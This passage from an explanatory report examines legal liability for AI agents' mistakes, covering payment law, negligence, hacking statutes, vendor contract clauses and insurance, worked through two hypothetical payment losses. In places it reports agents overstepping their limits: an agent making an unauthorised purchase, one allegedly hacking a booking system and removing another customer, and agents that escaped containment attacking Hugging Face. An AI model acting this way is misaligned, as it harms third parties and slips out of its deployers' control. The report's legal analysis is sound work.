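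Article 4A also applies only to payments, and it depends on an agreement between the bank and its customer. It could not have divided the loss of PocketOS's database between PocketOS and Railway, though a contract between them could have used similar rules. Article 4A fits best when someone steals the agent's credentials. If a thief copied the payment agent's key from the manufacturer's server and used it to send an order, a court could follow the four steps almost unchanged, and the manufacturer would probably lose at the fourth.

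### Undoing a mistaken transaction

Another model law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), lets people undo some mistakes made with automated systems. Stern and Greenwood report in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that 49 states have enacted it. In their hypothetical example, a shopping agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. On their reading, the customer can reverse the purchase if the agent offered no way to prevent or correct the error, and no contract can take that right away.

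The statute protects only an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's automated system. A shopper who types 100 instead of 1 when ordering mugs from a store's agent clearly qualifies, provided the shopper reports the mistake promptly and hasn't used the mugs. It is less clear that a shopper qualifies when their own agent made the mistake.

Companies can use a different part of the same section. Suppose the manufacturer and its bearings supplier agree that the supplier will confirm any order above 5,000 pieces. The manufacturer's agent orders 10,000 instead of 1,000, and the supplier ships them without confirming. The manufacturer can avoid the order because it followed the procedure and the agreed check would have caught the error. Stern and Greenwood say the consequences of these rules for agents are largely untested. They recommend letting customers review a transaction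 before it becomes final, because a customer who had that chance and didn't use it has arguably accepted the result.

### Strict liability or negligence

Lawyers disagree about whether a company should pay for all the harm its agents cause or only for harm it could reasonably have prevented. The first rule is strict liability, the second negligence. American judges sometimes express negligence as a comparison: a firm is careless if it omits a precaution for which

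*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* the size of the loss and *P* the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of that loss. In case A, testing the name check with a wrong account number might have cost €100. If the test lowered the probability of a €48,000 loss by only one percentage point, it was worth €480, and skipping it was careless.

Even when a company takes every precaution that passes this test, some harm remains, and under negligence the victim bears it. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against unapproved purchases. Haykel takes this as a sign that an agent can cause harm even if its design was not grossly negligent. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, and once a year an error that no reasonable test would catch costs an outsider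 €50,000. Strict liability would make the vendor pay, and the vendor could cover the cost by charging each customer €50 more a year. The price of the agent would reflect the harm it does, and the vendor would profit from inventing a precaution that no court yet requires.

The best argument for negligence is that both the vendor and the deployer can prevent harm. The vendor can't see that the manufacturer has given its agent a login that can pay any account. If the vendor paid for every loss regardless of fault, the manufacturer would have less reason to ask the bank for a narrower login. Strict liability for deployers creates the opposite problem, because it makes them answer for a model they can't inspect. Under a negligence rule, a court can consider what each party did.

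Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, expects American courts to keep applying negligence to AI makers, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. That standard makes it harder for victims to win while the industry is still working out what counts as reasonable care. Anat Lior, also a law professor, suggests that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. A payment to an account that doesn't match the one on file could support a similar inference. Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for firms whose hosting or deployment choices contribute to the harm.

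Haykel describes two ways to depart from ordinary liability. Lawmakers could offer companies immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure, or set up a fund that compensates victims without asking who was at fault. The fund would pay faster, but companies would have less reason to be careful unless those with worse records paid more into it.

Strict liability seems fairer when the victim had no say in the arrangement and no way to guard against the harm, like the tenant with the ruined furniture. Negligence or a negotiated contract makes more sense between two companies that each controlled part of the system. The EU has roughly followed this division, but it leaves out small businesses that never chose to deal with an agent and are no better protected than a private individual.

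### Hacking laws and the missing intent

Agents sometimes break into computer systems that nobody told them to enter. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a US Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with this. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Ohm doesn't regard agents as independent of their creators, but the people responsible for an agent may not have intended the access.

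In an Australian example from Axios, a user asked an agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The user may never have thought about how the agent would get the place, and the developer may not have known about the request. The agent chose the method, but it isn't a person whom a court can convict or order to pay.

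A law like AB 316 wouldn't fill this gap, because it stops a defendant from blaming the AI but still requires the claimant to prove every element of the claim, including intent where the statute requires it. In Mobley's case against Workday, for instance, the claims that required intent failed early, while those based on effects survived.

Intent is much easier to show when a company builds an agent to enter a particular system. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), a federal court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026 against Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged in to users' Amazon accounts at their request. The court found that the users' permission wasn't enough, because Amazon had not authorised the agent's access. By June the case was before an appeals court. If the ruling stands, a deployer's governance layer could permit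 a call that the user has fully consented to but that the owner of the other system is entitled to forbid.

Congress could extend the hacking law to companies that recklessly release agents able to break into other systems, meaning that they knew of the danger and ignored it. A broader offence based on carelessness could criminalise developers who misconfigured a test, so civil negligence claims seem better suited to ordinary mistakes. Consumer protection law is another route. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Zweifel-Keegan attributes the attack to OpenAI agents that the company had failed to contain properly.

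### Cases A and B

Some of these rules are American and the manufacturer is European, so in the table the same events are treated, where necessary, as if they had happened in the United States.

| Rule | Case A: €48,000 paid to a thief | Case B: €90,000 of lost production |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the supplier | The manufacturer still owes the price | The manufacturer may owe interest for late payment |
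| AB 316 | Neither manufacturer nor vendor can blame the agent | The same |
| Product Liability Directive | No claim, because a company lost money | No claim, for the same reason |
| AI Act | Probably not a high-risk use | Probably not a high-risk use |
| Article 4A | The manufacturer probably bears the loss, because its own agent sent the order | No help, because the bank had no order to carry out over the weekend |
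| UETA's right to correct errors | No help, because it protects individuals | No help, for the same reason |

In case A, the supplier doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, because it delivered the bearings and the manufacturer paid somebody else. The manufacturer's position improves if the supplier made the theft easier, for example by ignoring a warning that someone had broken into its email. Some American courts in such disputes have put the loss on whichever party was better placed to prevent the fraud.

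The manufacturer might have a claim against its bank. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the customer of a mismatch before the customer authorises a transfer. If a bank's failure to do this causes a misdirected payment, it has to refund the money. But business customers can opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches. If the manufacturer opted out, or if its agent received the warning and paid anyway, the bank is unlikely to owe it anything.

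If the governance-software vendor supplied the faulty name check, the manufacturer could claim that the product didn't do what the vendor had promised. Otherwise the manufacturer can pursue only the thief.

In case B, the supplier's legal claim is small. EU law on late payment entitles it to interest at eight percentage points above the European Central Bank's reference rate, plus at least €40 for recovery costs. At about 10% a year, three days' interest on €12,000 is roughly €10. The €90,000 is the manufacturer's own loss, which it can recover only if the supplier had no right to stop deliveries so soon, or if a vendor's faulty check caused the hold.

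A claim against the vendor would face a long-standing limit on liability for unforeseeable losses. In *Evra v. Swiss Bank* (1982), a bank failed to carry out a transfer of $27,000, and the company that had ordered it lost a ship charter worth about $2 million in profits. A federal appeals court refused to make the bank pay because the bank had no reason to expect so large a loss and the company could have avoided it by paying earlier. Article 4A later adopted a similar limit, so a bank that delays a transfer generally owes only interest and some expenses unless it has agreed in writing to cover more. The manufacturer would have to show that the vendor could have foreseen that a held invoice might stop a factory, and explain why nobody looked at the hold until Monday.

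## How contracts and insurance divide the cost

The manufacturer owes its supplier €48,000 regardless of its contracts with the firms that built its agent. The supplier isn't a party to those contracts, so they can't reduce its claim. They affect only whether the manufacturer can pass on some of the cost. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), it often can't. The law firm gives an example much like case A, in which an agent wrongly authorises a supplier payment. The vendor's disclaimers often leave the customer with that loss, even if the customer configured the agent correctly.

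### What the vendor promises

A warranty is a promise about a product that entitles the customer to a remedy if the promise is broken. Software vendors usually promise only that the product will match its documentation, so the documentation's wording matters. Suppose a vendor supplied the name check in case A. If the documentation said the check compares account numbers, the vendor broke its promise. If it said only that the check "verifies payee details", the vendor could argue that comparing names was enough.

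Business Law Today (2024) recommends warranties because they give a business a remedy when an AI system doesn't perform as the vendor promised, formally or informally. But informal promises are hard to enforce under standard terms. Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026), which covers its Agentforce agents, replaces all earlier proposals and statements, written or oral. So a salesperson's assurance that the agent will notice a changed account number probably couldn't be enforced. Salesforce can also update its documentation during the contract, so a customer should keep a copy from the day of purchase.

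A customer may recover nothing even when a vendor breaks its warranty. In most countries, a Salesforce customer's only remedy for that breach is to end the contract and get back the fees it has prepaid for the remaining term, and only if Salesforce hasn't fixed the fault within 30 days of written notice. Under such terms, a vendor that repaired the name check within a week would owe nothing for the €48,000 already lost.

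### Indemnities and limits

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs when an outsider makes a claim. Anthropic, OpenAI and Salesforce all indemnify customers against claims that their services infringe intellectual property. These indemnities don't cover a claim from a supplier who was never paid.

The customer's promises to the vendor can be broader. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, customers must cover third parties' claims related to applications the customers build on OpenAI's models. If somebody harmed by the manufacturer's payment agent sued OpenAI, the manufacturer might have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages, without limit.

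Two other clauses limit what the vendor pays the customer. A liability cap sets a maximum, usually the fees for the past 12 months. An exclusion of indirect loss rules out compensation for certain kinds of damage, such as lost profits.

The cap can be much lower for new features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI accepts no liability for its betas. A deployer that lets a beta agent make payments therefore bears nearly all the risk.

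### Changes, logs and help after an incident

A vendor can change the model after the customer has tested it. OpenAI promises an email if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that changed how the agent reads invoices, without removing a feature, might not trigger the email. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give 30 days' notice of most changes to the terms themselves but do not promise notice of changes in how a model behaves.

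These contracts are also one-sided about information. Customers must answer Anthropic's reasonable requests about whether they are following its usage policy, but Anthropic takes on no matching duty to help a customer investigate a loss. For models it designates as "Covered Models", Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for safety reviews, even if it had earlier agreed not to, and this provision doesn't give the customer a right to see them. OpenAI will supply a report once a year from an independent audit of its security, but that report wouldn't show what an agent did at a particular time.

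In case A, the investigator might have only a week to secure the model vendor's copy of the agent's session. A more useful clause would require the vendor to preserve all relevant records within a day of hearing about an incident and hand them over within, say, ten days.

Some customers negotiate terms written for agents. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation* (2025) describes "kill-switch" rights, which let a customer suspend an agent immediately even if the vendor disagrees, and shadow mode, in which the agent runs alongside the existing process without affecting live decisions. The manufacturer hardly needs a kill-switch clause for its payment agent, because it can cancel the agent's bank login itself. The right matters more when the vendor runs the agent and holds the credentials. Suspending the agent may not save the customer money, because some fees, such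 as Salesforce's, are generally non-cancellable.

### Published terms compared

The table compares the standard terms of two model developers, an enterprise-agent vendor, and Microsoft's free Agent Governance Toolkit. Large customers can often negotiate better terms.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Salesforce | Microsoft's toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | None shown | May 2025; service terms November 2026 | June 2026; AI notices May 2026 | Toolkit released April 2026 |
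| Promise about performance | None | Matches documentation | Matches documentation | None |
| Customer's responsibility | Judge whether outputs suit the use and need human review | Oversee agents and answer for their actions | Answer for all generative output | Everything |
| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
| Cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees | No liability at all |
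| Indirect loss | Excluded | Excluded, with similar exceptions | Excluded | Excluded |

Every major enterprise AI provider disclaims warranties on the accuracy of outputs, as the workplace technology publication Reworked reports, citing OpenAI's "as is" clause as an example. But OpenAI and Salesforce do promise that their services will match the documentation. If the documentation describes precisely what a check does and the check fails to do it, that promise could be enough to establish a breach.

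Microsoft supplies the toolkit free of charge under the MIT licence, a common free-software licence, "without warranty of any kind". The licence also excludes liability for any claim or damages. These terms are reasonable for a free product, but they leave a firm with nobody to claim against if the rule engine fails.

Paying for governance software doesn't necessarily shift much of the cost to the vendor. Rungate, a small vendor, promises paying customers that its service will substantially match its documented behaviour, but offers only service credits or a refund if it doesn't. Its terms also state, "We are not liable for outcomes your agents produce." AgentGuard's *Terms of Service* state that the product doesn't approve the customer's business actions or replace the customer's review process. That is a fair description, because AgentGuard sells software that records and verifies what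 happened. The disclaimer is harder to accept from a vendor whose product decides which actions go ahead, because the customer paid it to stop harmful ones.

The nearest thing to a systematic comparison comes from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compares its data on AI vendors with its data on software sold as an online service:

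| Clause | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack also reports that 33% of the AI vendors indemnify customers against intellectual property claims. The analysis is based on "a sampling" of AI contracts, but the number is not given. In a random sample of 100, the gap in vendors' caps could easily be chance, but the gap in documentation warranties could not. Even 30 contracts would probably be enough to establish the gap in warranties. However, nothing suggests that the sample was random, and the figures cover AI products in general, not agents or governance layers.

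### The vendors' case and the deployers' case

Vendors argue that the customer decides what an agent can do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state this position most clearly. Under them, customers choose the access, authority and instructions they give OpenAI's agents and are responsible for the agents' actions and transactions. Customers must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task" and monitor their accounts for errors.

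Price supports this argument too. A vendor may charge the same €60,000 a year to a firm that pays small invoices and to one that moves millions, and it can't easily tell how much each could lose. If it had to cover every loss, cautious customers would pay higher fees to subsidise careless ones. A single bad update could also affect all its customers at once. If an update cost 1,000 such customers €100,000 each, the vendor would owe €100 million, while earning only €60 million a year from them.

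Deployers reply that they can't inspect or freeze the model, and that the vendor chooses the defaults, the built-in safeguards and the timing of updates. Standard terms can worsen their position. Under Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Notices and License Information* (2026), the customer "assumes all responsibility" for generative output, including its accuracy and safety. But the main agreement forbids access to the services "for purposes of monitoring their availability, performance or functionality". Salesforce probably doesn't mean to stop customers from testing their own agents, since they couldn't otherwise ensure the output was accurate. A customer should still get written permission to test, especially if it plans to keep testing after launch.

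Both arguments are sound within limits. The vendors' argument is stronger for the agent's bank login and the €50,000 limit, which the manufacturer chose, while the deployers' is stronger for a hidden model update. Neither justifies a vendor's refusal to pay when its own check doesn't work as documented.

### Assigning each risk to the party that controls it

An obvious compromise is for each party to bear the risks it can control. The party that can prevent a loss then has a reason to do so. A clause in HiddenLayer's *Product Specific Terms* fits this rule. The company sells security software that finds a customer's AI systems. Only the customer can give it access to the places it needs to search, and the company isn't liable for missing systems in places where the customer hasn't given it adequate access.

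Anthropic's clause on suspending its service fits the rule badly. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if, for example, a supplier cuts off something it needs, or if providing the service would become materially more expensive. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses. A suspension on a Friday afternoon could leave the manufacturer's invoices unpaid, much as in case B. The manufacturer does not control the suspension, although it does control whether someone is ready to pay urgent invoices by hand.

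The rule fails when either party could have prevented the same loss. Suppose a model update makes the agent misread the account number on one invoice in every 1,000. At 100 invoices a week, that is about five wrong payments a year. The manufacturer compares only names, but a working check of account numbers would have stopped nearly all of these payments. They also wouldn't have happened without the update, so the rule assigns the whole loss to both parties.

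Mack suggests adjusting liability to the AI's level of control, the customer's input and exposure to regulation, but doesn't explain how to weigh these factors. *AI Contract Provisions*, a template from the anonymous publisher AI Standard of Care, bases liability on fault instead. The vendor would indemnify the customer against claims arising from the vendor's negligent development, testing or support, which leaves the two sides to argue about negligence after the loss.

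Dividing the work beforehand would be more practical. The vendor could promise 14 days' notice of any model change, and the manufacturer could promise to rerun its tests within that time. If the vendor gave no notice, it would cover the misdirected payments. If it gave notice and the manufacturer ran no tests, the manufacturer would bear the loss. They would still need a fixed split, perhaps half each, in case an error got through even though both had kept their promises.

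### What the manufacturer could recover

Suppose the manufacturer pays a governance-software vendor €5,000 a month, and their contract caps liability at the past 12 months' fees, or €60,000. It also excludes indirect loss, including lost production. If the vendor breached a duty and the manufacturer is entitled to damages, it can recover

*R* = min(*C*, *D*),

where *C* is the cap and *D* is the part of the loss that the contract doesn't exclude.

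In case A, the €48,000 loss is below the cap. The manufacturer can argue that the loss is direct because the vendor sold the check to stop payments to the wrong account. It may recover the full amount if the vendor promised to compare account numbers, but it recovers nothing if its own staff created the check.

In case B, the €90,000 is lost production, so the exclusion may remove all of it. That would leave about €50 in interest and recovery costs owed to the supplier. The table's figures apply only if the manufacturer can prove its losses and a court doesn't reduce them for the manufacturer's own carelessness.

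| Terms | Case A | Case B | Both, from the same faulty check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor breached no duty | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| A refund is the only remedy | €0 in damages | €0 in damages | €0 in damages |
| Damages, with the cap and the exclusion | €48,000 | About €50 | About €48,050 |
| Damages, with the cap but no exclusion | €48,000 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Damages, with neither | €48,000 | About €90,050 | About €138,050 |

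One cap applies to both losses, so if both occurred, removing the exclusion would let the manufacturer recover only about €12,000 more. The manufacturer would also need a higher cap. It could ask for a cap of €150,000 for failures of the payment check and keep the ordinary cap for everything else.

It should also look at how the contract calculates the cap. If the cap counts only fees already paid, and the manufacturer had paid just three months' fees before the fraud, the cap would be €15,000. A fixed minimum keeps the cap from falling that low. A court might also reduce the award because the manufacturer never tested the check. If it put a quarter of the blame on the manufacturer, the €48,000 would become €36,000.

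Small differences in wording can decide case B. Salesforce excludes "any lost profits, revenues, goodwill, or indirect" losses, which rules out lost profits, direct or indirect. Anthropic excludes indirect and consequential damages "including" lost profits and production. A customer could argue that this excludes lost production only when it is an indirect loss. English courts have traditionally read "indirect or consequential loss" narrowly, as loss that arises only from special circumstances the other side knew about. On that reading, lost production that results naturally from a breach might be a direct loss. Anthropic's European customers contract under Irish law, though, so an English precedent might persuade an arbitrator but wouldn't settle the matter.

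### The same product in Munich and Vienna

The governing law can matter as much as the contract's wording. In Salesforce's contract, it depends on the customer's home country, so a manufacturer in Munich gets German law and one in Vienna gets English law.

German law restricts how far a company can limit its liability through standard terms, even in contracts with other businesses. Salesforce therefore accepts unlimited liability to German customers for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If Salesforce breaches an essential duty through slight negligence, it pays for foreseeable damage typical of the contract, up to 12 months' fees. For a product that checks payments, a payment to the wrong account is clearly foreseeable, while a factory shutdown caused by one late invoice is much less so.

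The manufacturer in Vienna can get only the refund for a broken warranty, and the contract excludes liability for lost profits and business interruption. English law lets courts strike out some unreasonable limits in standard terms, but generally not when the contract is under English law only because the parties chose it, so the Austrian customer probably wouldn't benefit. The same fault could therefore cost Salesforce far more in Munich than in Vienna if the customer in Munich could prove gross negligence.

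### Insurance for stolen money and lost production

Insurance can cover some of the losses that the contract leaves with the manufacturer. Crime insurance covers stolen money, but American courts have disagreed about whether it covers payments a company makes using forged payment details. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a toolmaker's computer fraud cover applied to about $834,000 that the company had sent to a thief posing as its Chinese supplier. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), another appeals court had rejected an oil company's claim after a similar fraud, reasoning that the thieves' email was incidental to payments the company itself had authorised.

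Many insurers now offer separate cover for payments made through deception. It often has a lower limit, and some insurers require the company to confirm changed bank details by phone. The wording may also require the thief to have deceived an employee, and in case A no employee looked at the invoice. The manufacturer should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers a deceived agent.

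Case B is harder to insure. Cyber policies often cover lost income when an attack or a system failure interrupts the business, usually after a waiting period of several hours. The factory stopped because a supplier hadn't been paid, but the governance layer was running normally when it held the payment, so an insurer could reasonably say that no system had failed.

### AI exclusions and policies written for AI

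Many older policies don't mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders unsure whether those policies cover it. Insurers have begun to resolve this by excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which excludes claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI.

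The scope of an exclusion matters because agents combine AI with ordinary software. In case A, generative AI read the forged invoice, but the fault was in a simple comparison of names. A narrow exclusion might not apply to that fault, while an exclusion for any loss connected with AI probably would. Verisk's forms wouldn't affect case A or B, because they apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage. They could matter to a landlord whose heating agent caused a pipe to burst.

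Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla began offering, through the Lloyd's of London market, a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it, for example if its share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy would suit a model that gets worse after an update, but it probably wouldn't cover case A, because the name check had been wrong from the start and never got worse.

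The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for agents with a standard, AIUC-1. Firms must restrict unsafe tool calls, log what the system does and assign people to approve changes to meet the standard. These requirements closely match the controls that were missing or weak in case A. An insurer can check for them before it sets a price, though there have been too few claims to show how much each control reduces losses.

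A company that describes its controls inaccurately may lose its insurance cover. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers said the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A firm that tells its insurer that a governance layer checks every payment should first confirm that the layer is enforcing its rules and that the agent cannot bypass it.

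Logs also matter when the firm makes an insurance claim, because it has to prove what it lost and how. After paying, the insurer can usually take over the firm's claim against the vendor, but the liability cap and exclusions in the vendor's contract still apply, so an insurer may want to read those terms before it offers cover.

Insurance isn't always worth buying for losses of this size. If the manufacturer had to bear the first €10,000, a policy would pay at most €38,000 in case A. At an assumed premium of €4,000 a year, the manufacturer would break even only if such a fraud happened about once every nine and a half years. It could survive a €48,000 loss without insurance. A firm like PocketOS might not survive the permanent loss of its only database, so cover for that is worth more to it than the loss it would expect in an average year.
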